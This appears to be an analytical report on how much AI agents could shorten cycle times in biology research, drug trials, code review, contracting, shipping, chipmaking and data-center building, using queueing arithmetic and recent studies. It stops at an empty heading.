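It is harder to see how long chains of discoveries could become ten times as fast. If ten successive discoveries now take five years each, completing them all in five years would leave six months for each. At a minimum of 64 days per round, as in the mouse example, six months allows only two complete rounds. A discovery that needed ten such rounds would take 21 months, so fitting it into six would require better choices or a quicker kind of experiment. Trials in people would take additional time.

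If progress means the number of discoveries per year, however, much of the gain could come from running more projects at once. No project would have to finish sooner, but laboratories would need many more mice, machines and staff.

So far there is little sign of a tenfold gain. The scientists in the Google and MIT survey saved about seven hours a week, and Hall writes that drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up as mathematics has. In LabBench, the test based on real laboratory decisions, the best agents met only about 41% of the criteria. These results are compatible with Amodei's forecast, which concerns AI that surpasses leading biologists and allows about ten years for it to have its effect. But the forecast depends on abilities that agents have not yet demonstrated in the laboratory.

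### Predicting instead of testing

Researchers can also save time by predicting a result instead of running the experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already makes this possible for many purposes. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has compared AlphaFold's output to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure counts the time an experiment would have taken for every prediction, including experiments that nobody would have run. AlphaFold does save time for a researcher who needs a particular shape and would otherwise have waited for it.

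Predicting which explanation is right could save even more time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave a problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent. His team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, and had not published the answer. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's at the top. Penadés would still have needed experiments to confirm it, but an early list might have saved years of testing other ideas.

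In another case, Gary Peltz at Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Neither of the two he chose worked in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If two of the five drugs worked, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time, and Google DeepMind chose which cases to report. It also says the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields.

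Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why biology lags behind mathematics in AI-driven discovery. A computer can check a mathematical candidate almost instantly and at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer, so models also have fewer results to learn from.

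Some biologists hope to replace many of these tests with a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a real cell would respond. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* describes early versions that use a cell's RNA at one moment to predict its RNA at the next. Faster experiments would supply the data to improve these models. A single large experiment like the mouse atlas could then make many later ones unnecessary.

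The atlas also shows how difficult the predictions are. Grin2a and Grin2b are closely related genes for two parts of the same receptor, but in one type of neuron, switching off one tended to have the opposite effect to switching off the other on the genes that responded to both. The effects of switching off Mef2c in neurons matched earlier mouse studies fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7, but had almost nothing in common with its effects in microglia, the brain's immune cells (0.05). Other pairs, such as Tsc1 and Tsc2, behaved alike. A model that could distinguish these cases in advance would save at least three weeks for every experiment it replaced. Even without that ability, a model might help a team decide which genes to test first.

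## How far can drug trials be shortened?

A company has to test a new drug in people before selling it, and this usually takes longer than all the laboratory work. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, describes the usual path. In discovery, researchers look for a target in the body, such as a protein that drives a disease, and a molecule that acts on it. After preclinical tests in cells and animals, the company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before trials begin. Three phases of trials follow, and then the FDA reviews the results.

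| Stage | Purpose | Typical years |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a target and a molecule | 4.5 |
| Preclinical | Test it in cells and animals | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that it works in several hundred patients | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | Measure benefits and harms in 300 to 3,000 patients or more | 3.3 |
| Review | Decide whether to approve it | 1.3 |
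| Total | | 16.0 |

The first two durations come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* and the other four from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which uses data from 2011–2020. The two papers cover different sets of drugs, so the total is rough. If agents finished discovery and preclinical work instantly, 10.5 years would remain, a speedup of 1.5x. Sertkaya and Berger cite an estimate of 31 months before the trials and 95 months for the clinical phase. With those figures, the speedup would be 1.3x.

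The clinical part has not been getting shorter. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, it took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, blames slow enrollment, longer trials and longer gaps between them. These figures are weak evidence about today's AI, because a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 began them in about 2015.

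### Inside a trial

To begin a trial, the company writes a protocol (the plan of the study), gets approval from ethics committees and negotiates a contract with each hospital. The hospitals then recruit patients, treat them and follow them up, and the company cleans and analyzes the data. In the following example of a Phase 3 trial, the 16 months for recruitment are close to the median IQVIA reports for 2025. The other figures are invented.

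| Step | Months now | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, approvals and contracts | 8 | 4 |
| Recruitment | 16 | 12 |
| Treatment of the last patient | 6 | 6 |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 6 | 6 |
| Cleaning and analyzing the data | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

The speedup is 1.38x. Committees and hospital lawyers still have to agree to what the agents draft, which can take a while even where trials start fairly quickly. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* finds that only 56% of new drug trials in China in 2023 began recruiting within six months.

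Agents can speed up recruitment by searching medical records for eligible patients and suggesting hospitals that treat many of them. But they can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease, and if every company uses such agents, the trials will compete for the same patients. Treatment and follow-up take as long as the protocol requires.

Even this speedup may be optimistic. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who fears that companies will use AI mainly for statistics and for documents to the FDA, rather than for setting up and enrolling trials at hundreds of sites. If agents shortened only the last step in the table, the trial would take 37 months, a speedup of 1.08x.

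### Waiting for people to fall ill

A vaccine trial can't end until enough participants have caught the disease. Researchers give half of them the vaccine and half a placebo, then compare the number of cases in the two groups. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of cases, so the protocol often sets that number in advance. This is called an event-driven trial, and once everyone has joined, the wait is:

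time = cases needed / (participants × share who fall ill per year)

Suppose a trial needs 150 cases, and 1% of participants across the treatment and control groups fall ill each year. With 30,000 participants there are 300 cases a year, so the trial reaches 150 in six months. With 60,000, it takes three months. But if the regulator also wants two years of safety data on everyone, enrolling more participants doesn't shorten that wait.

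The larger trial also takes longer to fill. If 5,000 people join each month, the smaller trial reaches 150 cases after 9 months and the larger one after about 8.5, because most of the extra participants join too late to contribute much. The last participant's two-year follow-up ends after 30 months in the smaller trial and 36 in the larger one. To save time, the company has to recruit faster as well as in larger numbers, or run the trial where the disease is more common. If 2% fell ill per year, the smaller trial would reach 150 cases after about six months.

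### Stopping early

An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial while it is running, under rules they set beforehand. They might drop a dose that isn't working, or move straight from Phase 2 to Phase 3 without setting up a new study. In the simplest version, they look at the results before the trial ends. If the vaccine in the example prevents 90% of cases, about 45 of the first 50 cases will be in the control group and 5 in the vaccine group. That difference is already convincing, so the researchers have their answer in a third of the time.

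As with machine-learning experiments, repeated checks make false results more likely. If researchers test a useless drug once, at the conventional 5% threshold, they will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, the figure rises to about 14%. Researchers therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks. Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the drug's benefit, and they provide less information about side effects.

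### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can also measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that usually goes along with the outcome patients care about. Cancer trials often measure how long a tumor takes to start growing again, because waiting to see who lives longer can take years more. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in a global trial, the drug ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer longer than the standard drug Keytruda with chemotherapy, but nobody knows yet whether patients will live longer.

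A surrogate can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial that counted deaths, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" on the basis of a surrogate, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that this saves about three years. But *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that 19 rare-disease drugs with accelerated approval and other fast-track measures took a median of 7.2 years, the same as 28 that had only the other measures. One cancer drug, adagrasib, took only 2.9 years. The saving seems to depend heavily on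 the disease and on how soon the surrogate responds.

AI might find better surrogate endpoints in old medical data. But researchers need trials that ran until the real outcome was known to show that a new surrogate is reliable, so this approach works best for diseases that already have many such trials.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The largest reduction in drug trial time so far came before AI agents existed. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use that December. The previous fastest vaccine, developed for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

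The laboratory work was fast because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines. Moderna injected its first volunteer about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The companies then overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Moderna began Phase 3 in July while its Phase 2 trial was still running. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the two phases in one protocol and counted the Phase 2 participants toward Phase 3. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

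Manufacturers also made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so the first deliveries could leave within days of authorization. The US government paid for much of this early production. Some of these investments failed. Merck, for example, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021.

Cases accumulated quickly because of the pandemic. Pfizer and BioNTech's Phase 3 trial enrolled about 43,000 people and started in late July. The companies announced results based on 94 cases on November 9, and the final analysis, based on 170, nine days later. People in the placebo group were falling ill at a rate of about 7% a year, and the average across both groups was nearly 4%. At the 1% rate in the earlier example, the trial would have needed almost four times as much observation to collect as many cases.

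Nobody found a way to speed up the safety follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines. The FDA asked for a median of two months of data after the last dose and authorized the vaccines while longer follow-up continued. Doctors first linked the vaccines to a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, in 2021, after millions of people had received them. A trial of 40,000 people was probably too small to reveal the link, even with longer follow-up.

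Trials for most diseases are much harder to shorten. Recent trials of Alzheimer's drugs followed about 1,800 patients for 18 months, because the disease progresses slowly and a difference between the drug and placebo groups takes time to appear. If the difference grows steadily, it is half as large after nine months. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many patients, so a nine-month trial would need about 7,200. Recruiting them could easily take longer than the nine months saved, and the trial wouldn't show whether the benefit lasted.

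Overlapping the phases is also harder to justify for an ordinary drug. Only about a third of drugs get past Phase 2, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). A company that started Phase 3 early could save up to 3.3 years with a good drug, but about two times out of three it would give many patients a drug that would go on to fail Phase 2.

### AI-designed drugs

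Companies have used AI to design drugs for about a decade, so there is some evidence on how much time it saves. Insilico Medicine reported that rentosertib, its drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs, took less than 30 months from the choice of a target to the first trial. The table's averages for discovery and preclinical work add up to 5.5 years, so the drug saved about three years. That would make the whole 16-year path 1.23x faster, but Insilico's best-known drug is unlikely to be typical.

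Once rentosertib reached people, it progressed at a more ordinary pace. Insilico first tested it in volunteers in late 2021, and in 2026, PharmaVoice reported that it was moving into Phase 3 in China. The first two phases thus took about four and a half years, compared with an average of about six, but a single drug is weak evidence. The Phase 3 trial lasts 52 weeks, and designing the molecule faster doesn't make lungs scar or heal any faster. According to IntuitionLabs, an earlier study measured lung capacity after only 12 weeks and found an average gain of 98 milliliters at the highest dose.

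No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and the FDA should rule on it in early 2027. Work on it began around 2016, so approval would take about 11 years, even though its designers started with a target others had already validated. They also relied largely on physics simulations, and people disagree about whether the drug counts as AI-discovered. Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach Phase 3.

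AI seems to have improved drugs' odds of passing Phase 1 more than it has shortened trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase 1, substantially more than other drugs at similar companies, but that there was no difference in Phase 2. Roland sees an effect on success rates but not on overall speed, and warns that the sample is small. Some AI-discovered drugs have clearly failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial.

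Better odds in Phase 2 could save more time than faster design. If a company tests candidates one after another and each has a one-in-three chance of passing, it needs three attempts on average, or almost 11 years at 3.6 years each. With a one-in-two chance, it would need two attempts, or about seven years. To improve the odds, AI would have to predict whether a drug will work in patients, and its record so far shows no sign that it can.

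### Faster regulators

The FDA has tried to shorten several of the waits it controls. A voucher program announced in June 2025 set a target of one to two months for reviewing selected drugs, instead of six or more, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Preparation before the application adds about 60 days, according to the agency's question-and-answer page. Cutting the average review from 1.3 years to four months would save almost a year, which would speed up the 16-year path by a factor of about 1.06.

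McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal. Reuters then reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. The FDA also has more than 1,000 open jobs, and Bilodeau (2026) writes in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the shortage is affecting drugmakers. If agents help companies submit more applications, reviewers could become a tighter bottleneck.

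Other measures aim to shorten the time before trials. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* puts the average time from a company's first meeting with the FDA to its final application for a trial at more than a year. In a pilot the FDA opened in September, reviewers look at each part of the application as it becomes ready, hoping to find problems earlier (FDA, 2026). In June, the agency also told companies to stop submitting data that a first trial doesn't require. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that this can save 6 to 12 months. Agents could help with much of the work of preparing an application, though not with the animal tests it depends on.

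The gaps between phases may offer more time to save. They grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). In the spring of 2026, the FDA announced two trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that report results to it in real time. The agency hopes to remove most of the pause while a company finishes one study and prepares the next. Agents could help shorten this wait, since they can analyze data overnight and draft the next protocol while patients are still in treatment.

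In guidance revised this year, the FDA also clarified when a single large trial with supporting evidence can be enough for approval. Companies have traditionally run two. Running one instead saves money, but it saves little time if the two would have run at the same time without competing for patients.

Suppose all of this worked for one drug. AI design cuts the time before trials to 2.5 years, the review takes four months, and removing the gaps between phases saves one year (a guess). If agents also make every phase 1.38 times as fast, as in the invented trial, the drug takes about 8.8 years instead of 16, a speedup of 1.8x, and trials account for nearly six of the 8.8 years.

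## What happens to business cycle times when agents do the work?

In most business processes, work waits for people. An invoice waits for a manager to approve it, a contract for a lawyer to review it, and new software for a colleague to check it. How long each item waits depends on how much work is ahead of it in the queue, so agents that produce work faster can make each item wait longer.

### Queues near capacity

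Little's law applies to a reviewer's queue as it does to research projects: if λ items arrive per day and each stays W days on average, the average number present is L = λ × W. Suppose that arrivals and review times vary randomly, as in the simple queue described earlier, and that the reviewer can clear μ items a day. A new item finds L items ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ days, and so does the new item's own review, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives:

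W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can clear ten items a day:

| Arrivals per day | Share of time busy | Average days until an item is done | Average number of items held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

The wait rises steeply because a reviewer cannot use spare time in a quiet morning to review items that arrive in a busy afternoon. At five arrivals a day, the reviewer has plenty of time to catch up after a rush, but at 9.9 there is almost none. Above ten, the queue grows without end. With 11 arrivals a day, it grows by one item a day, so after 100 working days a new item waits about ten days.

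Suppose a team used to spend a day writing each change to a program and sent five changes a day to a reviewer who could clear ten. Agents cut the writing to a tenth of a day, and the team now sends 9.9. Output almost doubles, but each change takes 10.1 days instead of 1.2, because it waits ten days for review. If the reviewer could clear 11 changes a day, that wait would fall to 0.9 days.

Real reviewers rarely let a queue get this long. They hurry, put urgent items first or stop checking some things altogether.

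### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can check before it goes into the main version of the program. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase of 1.46x.

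The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company handled this mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

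He and colleagues measured delay as the time within which nine out of ten pull requests went from first commit to merge. For pull requests with a written human comment, this rose from about 63 hours before the increase to 114 hours at its peak, and was still 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped human review.

AI hardly shortened the time it took to complete a single code change. He et al. compared pull requests labeled as AI-written with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones took about 3% less time from the first saved code to the request for review, but about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. These figures exclude any speedup before the code was first saved. Still, most of the extra output seems to have come from having more changes under way at once.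 By Little's law, a company that triples its output without reducing the time each change takes has three times as many unfinished changes.

The extra speed did not visibly increase errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. After allowing for their usual rate of each, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new programs, so most companies should expect a smaller gain in output.

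### More code, few more releases

A merged change is still not a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their output by these factors:

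| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

With 1.3 times as many releases, a developer who used to publish a new version every 13 weeks would publish one every 10 weeks. Each feature may not reach users three weeks sooner, though, because the developer may be working on several projects at once.

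Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25, so extra code does little to replace the people who have to review and release it. In the formula Davidson used for AI research, this corresponds to a ρ of −3. If we assume that code and human effort have equal weight at one stage, unlimited code without more human effort would raise that stage's output by only 26%. Users may also be a bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

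Company records support the explanation that review holds up the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in data from 718 firms that reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions after firms adopted agents. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that they have since extended the data to August 2026.

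Revisions are especially costly in a busy queue, because each revised change has to go through it again. If a reviewer who can do ten reviews a day gets λ new changes and sends back a share r of everything reviewed, the average total time a change spends in review is:

time in review = 1 / (10 × (1 − r) − λ)

When seven new changes arrive each day and the reviewer sends back a tenth, each change spends half a day in review. If the reviewer sends back a quarter, each change spends two days in review. These times don't include the time the developer needs for revisions.

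Companies that sell software for tracking developers' work report even longer delays. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that with high AI use, the median time to a first review is 2.6 times as long as with low use, and the median time in review is 5.4 times as long. Tasks also spend 82% more time waiting. These comparisons do not show that AI caused the whole difference, and Faros has an interest in persuading companies that they need better measurements.

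Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026) covers more than 2,500 teams. Those that relied fully on agents cut their cycle time by 16% in six months, but what Plandek calls "lead time to value" fell by only 4%. If cycle time is part of lead time and the rest of lead time didn't change, cycle time made up about a quarter of it.

Work also piles up outside review. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes data on 28 million runs of automatic build and test programs. Activity rose on the separate copies of the code where developers try out changes, but throughput on the main version stayed flat or fell. Design reviews, legal compliance and decisions about what to build can also delay a release.

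### Shortening the review queue

An AI reviewer that only gives advice may save little time if the change still has to wait for a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI reviewers saved effort but sometimes produced more comments without shortening the delay. Developers mostly use AI in this supporting role. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but at most 23% had let it write review comments on its own.

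The wait almost disappears when nobody has to review the work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of that difference must come from the changes themselves, since developers are more likely to discuss difficult ones.

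Meta has automated approval for changes that seem safe. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how its system, RADAR, handles most of them:

1. It checks that the change comes from an eligible developer or an approved program and does not touch excluded code, such as code that falls under financial reporting rules.
2. A statistical model ranks the change by its risk of causing a failure. For trusted programs, the safest half of changes can continue. For people, the default is the safest 5%.
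3. A language model reads the code. To approve it, the model must find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automatic tests have to pass. Changes written by programs then go in after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

At Meta, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed, a speedup of 1.5x. Adams and colleagues report that the time to close a change fell by more than 330%, which is impossible as worded. Meta had to undo RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others, and they caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would probably have caused fewer problems even if people had reviewed them.

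Automatic approval can also speed up the changes that people still review. Suppose a reviewer gets nine changes a day and can clear ten, so each takes a day, including the wait. Software then starts approving 40% of them, easy ones that took only 20% of the reviewer's time. The reviewer now gets 5.4 harder changes a day and can clear 7.5, so each takes about half a day. The company in He and colleagues' study did not get the full benefit, because the number of changes grew at the same time.

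Smaller changes are another remedy. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that large changes delay reviews and make defects harder to find. If the reviewer with nine changes a day got each one in two halves, and each half took half as long to review, the average wait for a half would fall from one day to half a day. But every review takes some fixed effort, such as remembering what the program does. If this cut the reviewer's capacity from 20 halves a day to 18, the same number that arrive, the queue would grow without end.

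So far, code changes are getting larger. The median pull request in He and colleagues' study grew from 35 lines to 61, and Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines per change merged by a person roughly doubled in a year. Agents could split their changes into smaller ones, but a reviewer may then need longer to see how the parts fit together.

Removing sign-offs can save the most time. Suppose nine requests arrive each day, three managers must approve each one in turn, and each manager can handle ten a day. A request takes three days. If one signature is enough and the managers share the requests equally, each manager gets three a day and a request takes about a seventh of a day. This is 21 times faster because each request goes through one queue instead of three and each queue is far less busy.

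Some sign-offs add little safety. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites research that found a more formal review process took longer without finding more defects, and that the reviewer's expertise mattered most. The paper also mentions that reminding people about overdue reviews shortened cycle times. An agent could send those reminders at almost no cost. Other approvals, such as safety reviews of new AI models, are slow partly on purpose.

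The evidence on errors is less reassuring when companies skip review without a system for choosing which changes can go through. In Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), 31% more pull requests were merged without review, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, though the number of coding tasks grew faster. The report does not show that missing reviews caused the incidents, and larger changes or hastier testing could also have caused them. But each serious incident takes developers away from other work, so a company can lose some of the time it saved on approvals.

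### Contracts and hiring

Agents can draft a contract in minutes, but the other side has to agree to it. Suppose two companies exchange six sets of comments. Each set waits four days in a lawyer's queue and then takes the lawyer half a day, so the negotiation takes 27 days, 24 of them spent waiting. If agents write the comments but a lawyer still has to approve each set after the same wait, the negotiation takes 24 days, a speedup of 1.13x. If one company lets its agent reply immediately within agreed limits, the total falls to 12 days. If both do, they could finish within a day unless they disagree about something the agents aren't allowed to decide.

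Public contracts have fixed waits. Under European Union law, a public body that holds an open tender must normally give companies at least 35 days to bid, or 30 if they can bid electronically. After choosing a winner, it generally has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that the losers can object. A 2011 study for the European Commission put the typical time from the announcement to the decision at 108 days, and adding the ten-day wait brings the total to 118.

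If the buyer's labor takes 28 of those days (an assumption), agents that did it instantly would cut the total to 90 days, a speedup of 1.3x. Also removing every wait that the law does not require would cut it to 40 days, a speedup of 2.95x. Companies use the bidding period to write their bids. If their agents could do that in a day, most of the remaining wait would serve little purpose, but only lawmakers could shorten it.

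Hiring involves several queues followed by a fixed wait. In 2016 the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, put the average time to fill a job at 42 days. Reading applications, interviewing and discussing candidates might take four days of labor. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for people to apply, for several managers to be free and for someone to decide. The new employee may then have to give notice at their old job, and the basic legal notice period in Germany is four weeks.

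That makes about 70 days until the first day of work. Agents that did only the labor would save four days. If they also arranged interviews quickly and pressed managers for decisions, they might halve the 42 days, cutting the total to 49 days, a 1.4x speedup. But applicants have agents too. If applying takes no effort, a company may get several times as many applications, and any step that still needs a person will have a longer queue.

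### Freight and chips

Agents can do less to speed up physical processes. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that containers take an average of 44 days from arriving at a port in the exporting country to leaving the destination port. A ship at 16 knots needs about 27 days to travel the roughly 10,500 nautical miles from Shanghai to Rotterdam through the Suez Canal. If a shipment on that route took the average 44 days, the other 17 would go to loading, unloading and waiting in port, while the paperwork might take a few hours of labor.

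Agents that did the paperwork instantly would save almost no time unless a missing document was holding up the container. If better booking and faster customs clearance halved the time in port, the shipment would take 35.5 days, a speedup of 1.24x. Sailing at 20 knots would save about five more days but burn roughly 56% more fuel on the voyage, because fuel use per mile rises with about the square of the speed.

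A buyer can avoid the wait by ordering goods before needing them. If agents get better at predicting sales, a shop can have the right product in stock when a customer asks for it. Shipping still takes as long, but the customer does not have to wait for it. This works for ordinary goods, but much less well for a part made to one customer's design.

Making chips takes even longer. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, put the average time to process a wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips) at about 12 weeks, or 14 to 20 for advanced chips. Packaging and testing can take another six weeks. Machines do nearly all the work, so faster labor would hardly shorten this time. But a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns repeatedly to the same types of machine, often waiting in a queue. Manufacturers deliberately keep wafers waiting because idle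 machines are extremely expensive.

If a wafer spends four of the 12 weeks in machines and eight in queues (an illustrative split), halving the queues through better scheduling would make production 1.5x faster. Manufacturers already shorten the wait for urgent batches by moving them to the front, which makes other batches wait longer. Agents can help more before production begins. If they find a design error that would have required a second batch, the customer saves at least 12 weeks.

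### Data centers and the grid

The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a data center can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. If a data center needs a new line, the grid connection usually determines when it can open. Suppose construction takes two and a half years, the connection takes five, and both start at the same time. If agents and robots halved the construction time, the data center would still take five years to open.

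Agents could shorten parts of the connection. In the following split of the five years, all the durations are invented:

| Step | Months now | Months with agents | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the effect on the grid | 12 | 2 | Decisions by the grid company |
| Permits and land | 24 | 18 | Hearings, objections and negotiations |
| Equipment and construction | 24 | 24 | Factory queues and physical work |
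| Total | 60 | 44 | |

The 1.36x speedup depends on the grid company using agents for its own studies. If only developers used agents, they might file more applications for sites they were unlikely to use, and the queue would get longer.

Companies can save more time by avoiding the wait for the grid. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large data center in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines to supply power before the full grid connection was ready. Companies can also connect earlier by agreeing to use less power when demand on the grid is high. Both methods replace a slow step instead of speeding up the labor around it. However, gas turbines now have long waiting lists too.

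### Shorter cycles or only more output?

Cycle times should get much shorter when agents can take an item from request to result. Routine insurance claims, customer questions and small software repairs are good candidates, because most of the delay is spent waiting for someone to do work that agents can do, and software can check many of the results. The company still has to let agents make the decisions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI.

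If agents speed up only the work before a scarce expert's decision, a business is more likely to increase its output than to shorten its cycles. Law firms, engineering consultancies and software companies with strict human review are in this position. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey, paid for by a company that sells AI review tools, in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck. Shipping lines, chip factories and builders are limited instead by their ships, machines and crews. Agents may help them use these more fully, but each order can take longer when schedules are fuller.

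A company can also use part of the gain to shorten turnaround times. If agents let a team produce more than its reviewers can handle, the team can hold back the least useful changes. If a reviewer can clear ten items a day, receiving eight a day instead of nine halves the average time from submission to completed review.

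## What do deliberate waiting periods achieve?

Organizations build some waits into a process on purpose. A software company may run a new version for a week before release to see whether it fails, and a city may give residents a month to object to a building plan. If agents shorten such a wait, people may miss mistakes they would otherwise have had time to find. Other waits no longer have a purpose and can be removed without harm.

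### Waiting for faults to appear

In a soak test, engineers run a system under realistic load for days to find faults that build up slowly. Suppose a server has 16 gigabytes of spare memory and a faulty program uses up another 100 megabytes every hour. The server would crash after 160 hours, almost a week, so a one-day test would end without a crash. An agent that tracked memory use could notice the problem within hours. Better measurement can replace part of this wait, but only for faults with an early sign that someone thought to measure.

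In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users first. For a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault at least once, it needs roughly this much use:

user-days needed = 3 / (chance of the fault per user per day)

If the fault affects one user in 10,000 each day, the company needs 30,000 user-days. A first group of 10,000 users would provide them in three days, and a million users in about 45 minutes. But if staff then take a day to recognize the fault and withdraw the version, it affects about one more person in the small group and 100 more in the large one. Agents that recognized faults sooner would make a larger first group safer. They could also simulate users, but a staged release is mainly useful for finding problems that no simulation included. The rare heart inflammation linked to Covid-19 vaccines was likewise found only after millions of people had received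 them.

AI models may need longer tests as they improve. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that arise when many agents work together, when a task is very long or when a model remembers earlier work. A company can run a thousand independent one-hour tests at the same time, but if a fault appears only after an agent has worked for two weeks, running more copies of the agent won't reveal it sooner.

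### Time to judge

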